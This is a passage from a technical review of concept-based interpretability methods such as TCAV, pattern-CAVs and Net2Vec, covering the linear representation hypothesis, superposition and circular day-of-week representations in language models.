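The scale of the activations can also make a classifier's weight vector point away from the concept's direction. Suppose a concept raises two units equally and a logistic regression gives them equal weights. If we multiply the first unit's activations by ten, the concept's direction becomes (10, 1). A tenth of the original weight on that unit now has the same effect, so the classifier's vector becomes (0.1, 1), and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.2. The difference of averages avoids this problem because it scales with the activations.

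Pahde and colleagues tested the vectors in real networks by making pairs of images that differed only in the concept and taking the difference in activations as the true direction. The concepts were a timestamp on photographs of skin, extra brightness in X-rays of children's hands, and body parts of computer-generated birds. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG16, pattern-CAVs were closer to the true direction than the weights of a support vector machine. The support vector machine was better at separating images with the concept from images without it.

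This standard suits pattern-CAVs, since the average difference within the pairs is itself a difference of averages. But it is also the right standard for TCAV, which is supposed to move the activations the way adding the concept would. Pahde and colleagues think a classifier's weights may be better for applications that only have to detect a concept.

The choice of vector also changed the TCAV scores. In the bird images, a single body part defined each of the ten classes and the other parts varied at random, so an accurate network had to use that part, and the part's score should be far from 0.5. Pattern-CAVs gave scores as far from 0.5 as possible for VGG16 and another network, EfficientNet-B0, while classifier weights gave less extreme scores. For ResNet18, all the methods gave the most extreme scores possible.

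The advantage of pattern-CAVs may be smaller for everyday concepts. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues found that pattern-CAVs and classifier weights had surprisingly high cosine similarities for the objects they tested. When they generated images to match each kind of vector, they usually couldn't tell the results apart. A difference of averages also removes only variation unrelated to the label, so if the horses in the probe images stand on grass, the average for "horse" includes the grass.

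### Concepts that occur together

Two concepts are entangled if the vector for one also responds to the other. To study this, *Explaining Explainability* (Nicolson, Schut and colleagues, 2024) introduces Elements, a dataset of artificial images in which the researchers control which properties occur together. Each image contains four shapes, each with a colour and a texture. The classes are combinations such as "striped triangles", and an image can belong to several.

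They trained a small convolutional network on each of three versions of the dataset. When every combination was equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive similarity. When only triangles could be red, but triangles could also be other colours, the similarity was slightly positive. When all triangles were red and nothing else was, the two vectors were nearly as similar as repeated vectors for the same concept.

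Entanglement also affected the TCAV scores for "striped triangles", a class that doesn't depend on colour. When every combination was equally likely, only "stripes" and "triangle" had high scores in several layers, but when only triangles could be red, "red" did too. The network recognised the class in all 2,374 test images that contained it, so Nicolson and colleagues conclude that it probably didn't use red and that the score was misleading.

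The perfect accuracy shows that the network didn't need red, since many of the triangles must have been green or blue. But every red shape in this dataset was a triangle, so the network could have used red as extra evidence without making mistakes. Testing it on red striped squares would show whether it did. Goyal and colleagues' earlier experiment is stronger evidence for the same problem, because they switched the colours of the bars and confirmed that the network's predictions didn't change.

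The vector for "red" also partly meant "not green" and "not blue", since the vectors for different colours tended to point away from each other. Nicolson and colleagues think the network encodes colours this way because a shape can have only one. However, their choice of comparison images could produce the same effect, because they compared images containing only red shapes with images of mixed colours, and the red images therefore had less of every other colour. If a network had a separate unit for each of three colours, subtracting the average of all the colours from each one would give vectors with cosine similarities of −0.5, or −0.2 with six colours. The similarities were also less negative in a version of Elements with six colours, which fits this explanation.

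With photographs, the entanglement depends on what the probe images show. In a ResNet-50, "hedge" was one of the closest concepts to "sidewalk", and many hedges in the probe dataset grew beside a path or road.

One remedy is to balance the probe images, as Storås and Sundgaard did with eye abnormalities, so that the other concept is equally common with and without the tested one. This isn't always possible when two concepts almost always occur together. Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025), in *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, instead adjust the vectors for all the concepts together and penalise any that aren't at right angles. They minimise

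L = L_CAV + α ‖CCᵀ − I‖²

L_CAV measures how well the vectors fit the activations, as in a pattern-CAV. The rows of C are the concept vectors, so CCᵀ is the matrix of their cosine similarities, which would equal the identity matrix I if the vectors were all at right angles. The number α sets the strength of the penalty.

They tested the method on 40 attributes of celebrity photographs, including "necktie" and "mustache", which often occur together. When they moved an image generator's activations along the ordinary "necktie" vector, the faces also gained mustaches and eyeglasses. With the adjusted vector, the faces gained a necktie with much less change to other attributes. The adjusted vectors were almost exactly at right angles to one another, and most still separated images nearly as well as before. Separation improved most for "pale skin" and worsened most for "young". If the penalty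 was too strong, the vectors stopped identifying their concepts.

The penalty imposes right angles between concept vectors whether or not the network encodes the concepts that way. In the earlier two-unit example, the vectors for brown and black hair were (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8). Removing what the "brown hair" vector shares with "black hair" leaves (0.22, −0.17), which is 28% as long. This remainder distinguishes brown from black but no longer stands for hair. Erogullari and colleagues therefore also offer a version that puts more weight on chosen pairs of concepts. The user has to decide which similarities between vectors come from the probe images and which belong to the concepts.

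### Disagreement between layers

An analyst fits a separate CAV in each layer, and the resulting scores can contradict one another. Nicolson and colleagues prove that, in general, vectors in two layers can't have exactly the same effect on a network. Let f be the function that turns an earlier layer's activations a into those of a later layer, and let u and v be the vectors in the two layers. They have the same effect if

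f(a + u) = f(a) + v

for every a. For this to hold, the slope of f must be the same at a and a + u. Nicolson and colleagues show that f must then be a linear function plus a function that repeats with every step of u. The repeating part can be constant, so purely linear layers meet the condition. A network could also meet it if one of its functions happened to repeat at exactly the right interval, but this is very unlikely.

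ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, shows why ordinary layers fail. If u adds 2 to a unit's total, a total of 4 becomes 6 and the output rises by 2. A total of −1 becomes 1, so the output rises by 1. A total of −3 becomes −1, so the output stays at zero. Because the output changes by a different amount in each case, no single v matches all three.

The proof rules out an exact match for all activations, but two vectors could still have nearly the same effect. Nicolson and colleagues measured the mismatch for "striped" in a ResNet-50. It was smaller for CAVs than for random vectors, and smaller still for a vector they had optimised to match the earlier layer's CAV, though even that vector didn't match exactly.

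To find out how often layers disagree about a TCAV score, they calculated a consistency score,

S = |2(p − 0.5)|

where p is the share of layers in which the concept's TCAV score is above the average for random vectors. If all eight of a network's tested layers agree, S is 1. If six agree and two don't, it is 0.5, and if they split evenly, it is 0. The average was 0.841 for Elements and 0.868 for 96 combinations of concept and class in the ResNet-50. If each of eight layers had given a random answer, the average would have been only about 0.27, so the layers usually agreed. But the score was 0.5 or lower for 23% of the combinations in Elements and 14% in the ResNet-50.

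These disagreements can occur even when every layer encodes the concept well. In Elements, the classifiers for shapes were more than 93% accurate in all the tested layers, but "cross" had a positive influence on the class "solid red squares" in one layer and a negative influence in the next. In the ResNet-50, stripes had a positive influence on "tiger" and "leopard" only in the last tested layer. An analyst who tested only one layer could reach either conclusion. Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the layers represent different aspects of a concept. When they generated images to match the "car" vectors, earlier layers produced boxy shapes and later ones produced recognisable parts of cars.

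### Stripes on the left

Because TCAV's classifier weights each position separately, its vector can mean "stripes on the left" instead of "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues check for this by calculating the length of the part of the vector for each position. Suppose a layer has two filters and two positions, and the weights are (0.6, 0.8) on the left and (0, 0) on the right. The lengths are 1 and 0, so activations on the right can't affect the TCAV score.

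When they put the striped shapes only on the left of the probe images, the longest parts of the vector were also on the left. They then used such vectors to study a network whose classes depend on position. For the class "striped triangles on the left", the concepts "stripes on the left" and "triangle on the left" had high scores, while the versions for the right often didn't differ significantly from random vectors. A vector tied to one position can therefore be useful if the analyst makes it deliberately. Early results suggest that vision transformers can have such vectors too, though the differences between left and right were smaller.

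A CAV may depend on position without its user noticing. For ordinary "striped" images, the positions each CAV was most sensitive to depended on the random images used to train it, and these differences cancelled out only when Nicolson and colleagues averaged over many CAVs.

Some preferences don't cancel out. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues mapped where the classifier's evidence came from by splitting its total for an image among the positions. The maps for "building" often highlighted the upper corners, perhaps because sky there suggests an outdoor scene. This happened much less when the classifier used a single weight per filter for all positions, as in Net2Vec.

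### A melanoma classifier

Nicolson and colleagues applied their checks to a ResNet-50 they had trained to detect melanoma, a type of skin cancer. Twelve of the fifteen concepts were medical signs labelled by experts, such as regular and irregular streaks. The other three were possible distractions: dark corners, dark borders and a ruler in the picture. For each concept, they used 70 example images and trained 30 CAVs.

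With random skin images for comparison, the classifiers for the medical signs were 50% to 65% accurate, hardly better than guessing. Nicolson and colleagues then used only comparison images that experts had labelled as lacking the sign, and accuracy rose to between 60% and 75%. The classifiers for the three distractions reached 80% to 90%.

The TCAV scores for the medical signs looked convincing with both sets of comparison images. Many were consistent across layers, and atypical or irregular signs had high scores for melanoma, as a doctor would expect. But with random comparison images, the vectors barely identified their concepts, so plausible scores are weak evidence that the vectors represent the concepts they are named for.

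The new comparison images also changed which vectors were similar. The vector for "regular blood vessel structures" now had a cosine similarity of 0.11 with the one for "irregular blood vessel structures", and zero or less with every other concept's vector. This pattern didn't appear with the random images. Nicolson and colleagues conclude that the vectors don't represent their labels, and suspect that opposite concepts became similar because they had the same comparison images.

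The similarity is weak, but it is to be expected if the comparison images show no blood vessel structures, because both vectors then point partly towards "has blood vessel structures". A relative CAV, trained on regular structures against irregular ones, would remove what they have in common. A vector's meaning therefore depends partly on the comparison images, even though its label describes only the concept images.

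The vectors for the distractions were better, but few of the results were clear. The vector for "dark borders" mainly covered the top of the image. Randomly flipping the probe images made the classifiers for the distractions more accurate and more of their TCAV scores significant, but the "dark borders" vector still covered some positions more than others. The ruler raised the melanoma score in one layer and lowered it in another. The classifiers for the two layers differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point, so Nicolson and colleagues had no reason to prefer either result.

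### A different probe dataset

In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (2022), Ramaswamy and colleagues, including Ruth Fong of Net2Vec, tested how much an explanation depends on the probe dataset. They explained the same scene classifier using two parts of Broden, ADE20k (19,733 images) and Pascal (10,103 images).

For each of 32 concepts found in both ADE20k and Pascal, they trained one CAV on each dataset. The average cosine similarity between the two CAVs for a concept was below 0.1. It was 0.27 for "ceiling" and −0.02 for "rock", so the two "rock" vectors were almost at right angles. Yet both sets of vectors detected their concepts well. On average, a random picture with the concept scored higher than one without it 92% of the time in ADE20k and 88% in Pascal.

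Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the vectors differ because the two datasets contain different kinds of images. Dogs appear in 12% of Pascal's images but 0.5% of ADE20k's. Bedroom images in Pascal often show a person or animal on a bed, whereas those in ADE20k usually show the whole room. But the low similarities don't prove that the vectors have different meanings. Classifier weights also adjust to cancel variation unrelated to the concept, and that variation differs between the datasets. Comparing pattern-CAVs, or testing each vector on the other dataset, would help distinguish these explanations.

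Other methods were also sensitive to the choice of dataset. Network Dissection gave about half of 123 units very different labels with ADE20k than with Pascal. For example, it labelled one unit "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. When Ramaswamy and colleagues predicted the classifier's answers from the labelled concepts in each image, "dog" was among the most important concepts for cornfields with Pascal, but not with ADE20k.

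They recommend using a probe dataset similar to the network's training images. To measure the mismatch between the two, they retrained only the network's last layer to reproduce its original answers on the probe images. The retrained network matched the original's answers on 75.7% of new images from ADE20k and 63.7% from Pascal. If the network's own features can't reproduce its answers on a probe dataset, a short list of concepts probably can't either.

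Anyone who can alter the concept examples can also deliberately make TCAV give misleading results, as Brown and Kvinge showed in *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2022).

### Concepts that are hard to recognise

Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that many concepts are harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain. Explaining "bathroom" by "toilet" and "shower", for example, suggests that the network first recognises the fixtures and then infers the room, which is less plausible if the fixtures are harder to learn than the room. They measured how well concepts and classes can be learned using normalised average precision, which is high if a classifier ranks images with the concept above the others. The normalisation adjusts for how common each concept is.

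The median was 7.6% for Broden's concepts, compared with 37.5% for the classes of the scene classifier. For a dataset of bird species, the medians were 2.3% for the concepts and 65.9% for the species. Another method had used five concepts to explain "bathroom". Their scores ranged from 9.6% for "screen door" to 39.9% for "toilet", all lower than the 43.3% for "bathroom" itself.

The comparison favours the classes, because a whole network was trained to recognise them. Ramaswamy and colleagues trained only a linear classifier for the concepts, using the features of an existing network. A network could also use part of a concept, such as the white curve of a bathtub, without being able to recognise bathtubs in general. Still, the results are a good reason to distrust an explanation based on a concept that the classifier can hardly detect.

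People have trouble with long lists of concepts too. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed 125 people photographs and asked which concepts were present and which of four scenes the network would predict. Some participants saw explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts, while others saw ten example images for each scene instead:

| Explanation | Concepts recognised | Network's answer predicted | Median time per image |
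|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 64.8% | 17.4 seconds |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 63.2% | 27.5 seconds |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 63.6% | 46.2 seconds |
| Example images | not asked | 60.0% | 11.6 seconds |

Participants also chose how many concepts they wanted in an explanation, knowing that longer explanations matched the network more often. Most (82%) chose 8, 16 or 32, and only 6% chose 64.

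Ramaswamy and colleagues derive an upper limit of 32 concepts from this. The limit is a sensible rule of thumb, but the study didn't find a number of concepts beyond which people can't cope. It tested recognition only up to 32 concepts, and performance was already falling between 8 and 16. The number of concepts hardly affected how accurately participants predicted the network's answer, and they did only slightly better than with example images. The limit applies to explanations that combine many concepts, so it matters less for an analyst who uses TCAV to test one or two.

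### What to check before using a vector

A user should first examine the probe dataset. Its images should resemble the network's training images, and those with and without the concept should otherwise differ as little as possible. Besides repeating the fit with new random images, the user can try another kind of comparison image or another probe dataset and see whether the conclusion changes.

The classifier's accuracy on new images is useful mainly for rejecting vectors. If accuracy is close to chance, the TCAV score isn't worth computing. Even when accuracy is high, the user should check the false positives, because a "horse" classifier that responds to empty fields has learned the wrong thing. A map of the image regions that drive the classifier's output can reveal the same fault, or a bias toward one part of the picture.

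Nicolson and colleagues also recommend comparing the vectors of related concepts. If "regular streaks" and "irregular streaks" are unexpectedly similar, the labels may be wrong, or the comparison images may have caused the similarity. Finally, they advise computing the TCAV score in several layers. A pattern-CAV is usually better for this than classifier weights, and the user should report any layers whose scores conflict.

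### Which faults affect Net2Vec?

Net2Vec's vectors can't represent a concept tied to a position, such as "stripes on the left", because each filter has the same weight at every position. Most of the other faults still apply to them.

Net2Vec also chooses its weights to separate images or pixels with the concept from those without it, so a large weight doesn't always mean that a filter responds to the concept. In the earlier example with three filters, the weights (1, 1, −2) marked the concept perfectly. Filter B has as much weight as filter A, although B is equally active inside and outside the concept, at one of three positions in each. Using the difference between each filter's average inside and outside the concept as its weight gives (2/3, 0, −2/3), so B has no weight. These weights describe the filters' responses better, but they miss position 3, so the IoU falls from 1 to 2/3.

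Entanglement affects Net2Vec's classification vectors much as it does TCAV's, but the segmentation vectors are less likely to include the surroundings. Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues saw this difference with a similar method that also learns from outlines. Their ordinary "car" vector responded to roads and buildings as well as cars, while the one learned from outlines responded to shiny metal. In their measurements, outlines and shared weights generally brought the vectors closer to the intended concepts. But outlines can't separate concepts that cover the same pixels, such as "grass" and "green".

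The proof about layers applies to any pair of vectors that researchers add to the activations. These can include Net2Vec's classification vectors, but not its segmentation vectors, which apply to thresholded maps. Net2Vec also depends on its probe dataset, Broden. If Broden's source collections show different kinds of bottle in different settings, a single "bottle" vector has to cover them all.

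## Is a concept really a single direction?

TCAV and Net2Vec both rely on the assumption that a network represents a concept as a direction in its activation space, which researchers now call the linear representation hypothesis. The checks on these methods are designed to find faults in a particular vector, on the assumption that a better one exists. If the hypothesis is false, better probe images won't help. For example, if a network represents near cars and distant cars in different directions, even a perfect set of photographs would give a "car" vector that is a compromise between the two.

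### Three claims under one name

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) separates three claims that researchers call the linear representation hypothesis. The measurement claim is that a linear classifier can read the concept from the activations. The intervention claim is that adding a vector to the activations changes the concept in the model's output without changing other concepts. The subspace claim is that the same difference recurs in different contexts, so "queen" minus "king" points the same way as "woman" minus "man".

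A vector may satisfy one claim and fail another. In the earlier example with picture brightness, the weights (1, −1) detected the concept best, but adding the concept to a picture moved the activations along (1, 0). *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise describes the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same.

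Park and colleagues work out how the three claims are related at the last step of a language model, where it scores possible next words. The model turns the text so far into a vector λ, and every word y has a vector γ(y). The probability that y comes next is

P(y | λ) = e^(λ·γ(y)) / Σ_u e^(λ·γ(u))

which has the same form as word2vec's formula. Dividing the probability of "queen" by that of "king" cancels the sum, so

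log [P(queen | λ) / P(king | λ)] = λ · (γ(queen) − γ(king))

If the subspace claim holds, the difference on the right is a positive multiple of some vector g that represents "male to female", and g is the same for "man" and "woman" and all similar pairs. The dot product λ·g then measures how strongly the text favours the female word of any pair. The subspace claim therefore implies the measurement claim, with g as the classifier's weights.

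The vector that changes a concept can differ from the one that reads it. Suppose there are two dimensions, the vector for "male to female" is (1, 0), and the vector for a capital letter ("king" to "King") is (0.6, 0.8). Adding (1, 0) to λ raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 1, but it also raises those of "King" over "king" by 0.6. To change only gender, we can add (0.8, −0.6), which is about 37 degrees from the vector that reads gender. This raises the log odds of "queen" over "king" by 0.8 and leaves those of "King" over "king" unchanged, because 0.8 × 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.

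This angle has no deep meaning, because training doesn't determine it. If we doubled one coordinate of every word vector and halved the same coordinate of every λ, all the dot products and the model's predictions would stay the same, but the angles between word vectors would change. Park and colleagues therefore define a new measure of angle that makes two concepts perpendicular if they can vary independently, as gender and capitalisation can. Under this measure, the same vector can be used to read a concept and to change it. They estimate the measure from the covariance of the word vectors.

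The image networks can be rescaled in a similar way. In a network with ReLU, doubling a unit's activations and halving the weights that the next layer applies to them doesn't change any prediction. The cosine similarities between CAVs therefore depend partly on the arbitrary scale of each unit.

### The test on 27 concepts

Park and colleagues tested the claims on LLaMA-2, a language model with 7 billion parameters. Their 27 concepts included gender, plurals, verb forms and translations between languages. For each concept, they compared the difference between the two words in each pair with the average difference for the other pairs. For 26 of the concepts, these differences lined up much better than differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and one of its parts, perhaps because a thing has many parts and no single direction leads to all of them.

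The researchers computed a vector from French to Spanish using only word pairs, and it also distinguished French Wikipedia passages from Spanish ones, while the gender vector did not. When they added the gender vector to the model's representation of "Long live the", "queen" replaced "king" as the most likely next word. So for these concepts, one direction supported all three claims.

Most pairs of concepts were also nearly perpendicular under the new measure, but this is weaker evidence. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* objects that the same pattern occurs almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. LLaMA-2's vectors have 4,096 dimensions, and in a space that large, two random directions usually have a cosine similarity within about 0.02 of zero.

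The theory covers only a model's final step, whereas TCAV and Net2Vec mostly examine middle layers. It also requires concepts with two contrasting values, such as male and female. A sequel, *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and colleagues, 2025), points out that many concepts, such as "animal", have no natural opposite. It gives each of these concepts a vector and represents a set of alternatives as a polytope, a shape with flat sides. Mammals, birds and fish, for example, would be the corners of a triangle. The sequel tests this on more than 900 concepts in the language models Gemma and LLaMA-3. However, *Intricacies of Feature Geometry* found that the polytopes also appear where they should not.

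### What an accurate classifier proves

Kim and colleagues, like Fong and Vedaldi, rely mainly on the measurement claim to find their vectors, and a linear classifier can satisfy it by accident. If three points on paper are not all in a line, a straight line can separate the points labelled "yes" from those labelled "no" however we label them. With four points at the corners of a square, a straight line can do this for 14 of the 16 possible labellings. In the two that fail, one pair of opposite corners is labelled "yes" and the other pair "no".

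With d axes, a linear classifier can fit every labelling of d + 1 points, barring special arrangements such as three points in a line. TCAV's classifier has tens of thousands of axes, so it can fit all 2⁶⁰ labellings of 60 pictures, including any split into two groups of 30. Net2Vec's classifier has only 256 weights and one constant, but it can still fit any labelling of 257 images. According to a theorem that Thomas Cover published in 1965, it can also fit half of all the labellings of 514 images.

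The simplest control is to test the vector on held-out pictures, as Kim and colleagues do, because memorising random labels does not help classify new pictures. A second control is to treat an arbitrary set of pictures as the "concept", fit a vector to it, and compute the vector's accuracy and TCAV score. Repeating this many times shows what results to expect when the pictures share no real concept.

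A classifier can pass both controls by memorising a list. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed a test for such memorisation in classifiers that read grammatical properties from language models. In their control tasks, each word gets a random label and keeps it wherever it occurs. A classifier can predict these labels in new sentences only by recognising each word and remembering its label. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

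The same idea applies to pictures. We could toss a coin for each of 200 kinds of object, label every picture of that kind "yes" or "no" based on the toss, then train a classifier on some of the pictures and test it on the rest. If a classifier is right 90% of the time about "striped" and 85% of the time about the coin tosses, it may have learned which kinds of object are usually striped rather than learning to recognize stripes themselves.

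A vector can pass all these controls without covering the whole concept. If 10% of the cars in a dataset are distant, a classifier can miss all of them and still find 90% of the cars.

### More concepts than units

If a network needs more concepts than a layer has units, as Fong and Vedaldi argue, the concepts can't all have perpendicular directions. According to the superposition hypothesis, the layer can still have a direction for each concept because the directions need only be nearly perpendicular. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) restate this hypothesis in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, describing the activations as a sum of many more concept vectors than the space has dimensions. Each vector is multiplied by the strength of its concept, and for any one input most of the strengths are zero.

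Suppose a layer has two units and represents three concepts by directions 120 degrees apart: "dog" by (1, 0), "car" by (−0.5, 0.87) and "tree" by (−0.5, −0.87). The dot product of the activations with each direction gives a reading for that concept:

| In the picture | Activations | "Dog" reading | "Car" reading | "Tree" reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog | (1, 0) | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| dog and car | (0.5, 0.87) | 0.5 | 0.5 | −1 |
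| dog, car and tree | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the next layer replaces negative readings with zero, it recovers a concept perfectly when that concept occurs alone. When two concepts occur together, it recovers each at half strength, and when three do, they cancel out. Superposition therefore works only if few of the concepts occur at once.

The overlap can be much smaller in a larger layer. With 256 units, we can add 256 directions to the 256 axes by giving every unit a weight of 1/16 or −1/16 and choosing the signs so that the new directions are perpendicular to one another. Each new direction has a cosine similarity of 0.0625 or −0.0625 with every axis, so they are at least 86 degrees apart. This gives 512 directions in total, and a construction from coding theory gives 33,024 with no greater overlap.

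The small overlaps still add up. If 16 other concepts are present at full strength, they typically change a concept's reading by about 0.25. If their effects all have the same sign, they can change it by as much as 1, which is as large as the reading of a concept that is actually present.

Superposition would explain why single units respond to unrelated things, since both units in the small example help represent several concepts. It also answers the argument that a network lacks room to give each concept its own direction. But it only shows that one direction per concept is possible, and a network may still use several directions for some concepts.

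### Concepts without a straight boundary

A network trained to recognise classes has to make the classes separable, but it doesn't have to separate every property they share. *Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) illustrates this with stripes. In a simple version, four classes lie at the corners of a square: zebras at (0, 0), horses at (2, 0), plain shirts at (0, 2) and striped shirts at (2, 2). A straight line can cut off any one corner, so the network can recognise each class. But the two striped classes are at opposite corners, so no straight line can separate them from the other two.

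Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore look for a region of activation space in which the concept is mostly present. They assume only that inputs with nearby activations tend to be alike in whether they contain the concept. The region can have several pieces, such as one around the zebras and another around the striped shirts. When a flat boundary separates the concept from everything else, the region is one side of that boundary, so a CAV is a special case.

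*Concept Gradient* (2022) also argues that a linear model is likely to fit any non-trivial concept poorly, which makes TCAV's sensitivities inaccurate. Its method accepts any concept function that has a gradient, so the direction that most increases the concept can change from picture to picture. Suppose the strength of a concept is the product of two activations. It rises fastest along (5, 2) for a picture with activations (2, 5), and along (2, 5) for a picture with activations (5, 2). These directions have a cosine similarity of 0.69, so no single CAV is right for both pictures.

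Because a curved boundary is more flexible than a flat one, it can fit random labels even more easily. In addition, 30 examples provide little information about the shape of a region with thousands of dimensions. Control tasks therefore matter more for these methods than for TCAV.

### One vector for each picture

Mikriukov, Schwalbe and Bade (2023) changed Net2Vec's training in *Local Concept Embeddings for Analysis of Concept Distributions* to find out whether real concepts split into variants. Net2Vec fits one vector to all the pictures of a concept, so rare variants disappear in the average. Their method instead fits a separate vector to each picture. A picture's "car" vector has to mark the cars in that picture and nothing else.

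Fitting vectors to small random samples wouldn't have worked. If 10 out of 100 pictures show distant cars, a random sample of 10 has less than a one-in-a-million chance of containing at least seven of them.

Mikriukov and colleagues applied the method to people, vehicles and animals in COCO, a collection of everyday photographs, which gave 3,212 vectors for 19 concepts in each layer. They tested three convolutional networks and three transformers. Four are classifiers, and the other two, YOLOv5 and DETR, are detectors, which also locate the objects they recognise. For the transformers, they arranged the patches' activations into maps.

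Mikriukov and colleagues then grouped the vectors by repeatedly merging the two most similar groups. In both detectors, the vectors for "car" formed groups for near, middle-distance and distant cars. In the classifiers, they found only the near and middle-distance groups. They suggest that the distant group is missing because ImageNet's pictures mostly show objects close up and because the classifiers' deep layers are too coarse for small objects. They decided by hand where to stop merging, so another researcher might count more or fewer groups.

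Some concepts also shared a group with other concepts. In all six networks, the vectors for "car", "bus" and "truck" were poorly separated. The measure of separation was the shortest distance from any of a concept's vectors to a vector of another concept, divided by the average distance between the concept's own vectors. This ratio was between 0.04 and 0.12 for "truck", but between 0.36 and 0.78 for "zebra".

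The pictures revealed two causes of the low distances. "Truck" covers vans, pickups and semi-trailers, some of which look like cars or buses. There were also labelling errors, including vehicles labelled both "car" and "truck". A single vehicle with both labels yields two almost identical vectors and brings the shortest distance close to zero, so the low figures don't show how much of "truck" really overlaps with "car".

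### Do several vectors work better than one?

If one direction is a poor summary of a concept, several vectors should outline it better. Mikriukov and colleagues compared the average IoU of five approaches. These are the results for the last layer they examined in each network:

| Network | Single filter | Net2Vec | Average of all local vectors | Best-matching group's average | Picture's own vector |
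|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv5 | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| MobileNetV3 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 0.51 | 0.67 |
| EfficientNet | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| DETR | 0.22 | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| ViT | 0.23 | 0.52 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.52 |
| SWIN | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

The single filters, which come from Network Dissection, did worst or tied for worst in every network. Each vector in the last column was tested on the same picture it was fitted to, so that column shows roughly how well any vector could do and isn't a fair comparison. The group averages can be applied to other pictures, but they have an advantage too, because the table uses whichever group matched best.

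Even so, Net2Vec's single vector did better than the groups in all three transformers. In EfficientNet, ViT and SWIN, it scored within 0.01 of the vectors fitted to individual pictures. In these layers, one direction seems to capture almost everything that a linear combination of the activation maps can. Failed training may partly explain the close match in ViT, since about 10% of the individual vectors for that layer had an IoU of zero in an earlier test.

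The gap was much wider in the middle of the networks. In DETR's middle layer, Net2Vec scored 0.45, the best-matching groups 0.51 and the individual vectors 0.75. Mikriukov and colleagues expect variants to be most common in shallow layers, where a network has not yet merged them into one concept. The scores fit this, but each individual vector also only has to separate a car from the background of one picture, which is easier.

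The background may also explain some of the groups. Mikriukov and colleagues point out that picking out a cat on a sofa might require a vector like "fluffy minus sofa", while picking out a cat beside a dog might require "fluffy minus dog". The vectors would differ even if the network represented both cats identically. Similarly, a near car may fill the frame while a distant one is surrounded by road. As one remedy, they propose placing the same object on many backgrounds before fitting its vector.

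Schwalbe's earlier study of near and distant people is less affected by this problem, because each of its vectors came from many pictures. Its vectors for different distances were largely similar, so distance probably has less effect on how a network represents an object than the separate groups suggest.

### The days of the week

Some concepts may need more than one direction for a different reason. In word embeddings, the months form a circle, and no single vector stands for "one month later". Engels and colleagues looked for such structures in large language models and asked when a set of dimensions should count as one feature.

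Under one definition, a feature is multi-dimensional only if it can't be split into parts that vary independently or never occur together. Latitude and longitude fail this test because they vary more or less independently, so they count as two features. Breeds of dog also fail, because a dog is normally of only one breed. The days of the week pass if they are spaced evenly around a circle. If Monday is at (1, 0), then Tuesday is at (0.62, 0.78) and Sunday is at (0.62, −0.78). Knowing the first coordinate leaves at most two possibilities for the second, and rotating the axes doesn't make the coordinates independent.

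Using directions found by sparse autoencoders, Engels and colleagues discovered that representations of days and months form circles in two language models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B. They then gave models 49 questions such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral answered 31 correctly, Llama 3 8B answered 29, and GPT-2 answered only 8, about as many as by guessing. Having the circle therefore doesn't mean a model can calculate with it.

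In Mistral and Llama, the researchers replaced the day's position on the circle with that of another day and set everything else in the activations to its average. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing all the activations did. Two dimensions therefore carried nearly all the information about the day used in the calculation.

This is strong evidence against the claim that every feature a model uses is one-dimensional. It is weaker evidence against concept vectors, because a linear classifier can still recognise each day. Monday, for example, lies further along (1, 0) than any other day. Engels and colleagues also consider the circle linear in a broader sense, since it lies in a flat plane. They found few other multi-dimensional features they could interpret, though they don't know whether such features are rare or their method missed them.

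### A ring or seven spokes?

Engels and colleagues also found that "very early on Monday" lies slightly towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. This suggested that the whole ring has meaning, including the gaps between the days. In October 2026, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim tested this on three language models in *Spokes, not a Ring*, and reported their main results for Llama 3.1 8B.

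Gupta and colleagues moved the model's activations around the ring in equal steps, starting in an early layer. The output hardly changed near each day and then changed rapidly on the way to the next. An earlier study had found smooth changes, but it had moved the activations in a late layer, close to the output. Gupta and colleagues also got smoother changes when they moved the activations in a late layer.

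The time of day lies mainly along another direction, at 88 degrees to the plane of the ring. Naming an hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the ring, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved it about as far. When the researchers moved the activations for sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" halfway to the next day, the model's predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. A step of the same length along the time direction changed it by one to two hours.

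The gaps don't seem to represent uncertainty between two days either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", the activations stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the ring. Gupta and colleagues therefore describe the days as seven spokes.

Along a spoke, the direction identifies the day and the distance from the centre reflects how certain the model is. A one-dimensional concept should behave this way, so the result supports the single-direction view for each day, even though the seven directions share a plane. The researchers acknowledge that low sensitivity may not reliably identify the states a model actually uses. Weekdays are also discrete, whereas a continuous concept such as colour might fill its ring.

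Gupta and colleagues cite another 2026 study, which found that a model can represent days or months in a circle without using the circle to do the arithmetic. This is compatible with the earlier replacement experiment, which showed that the model takes the day from the plane but did not show how it calculates the answer.

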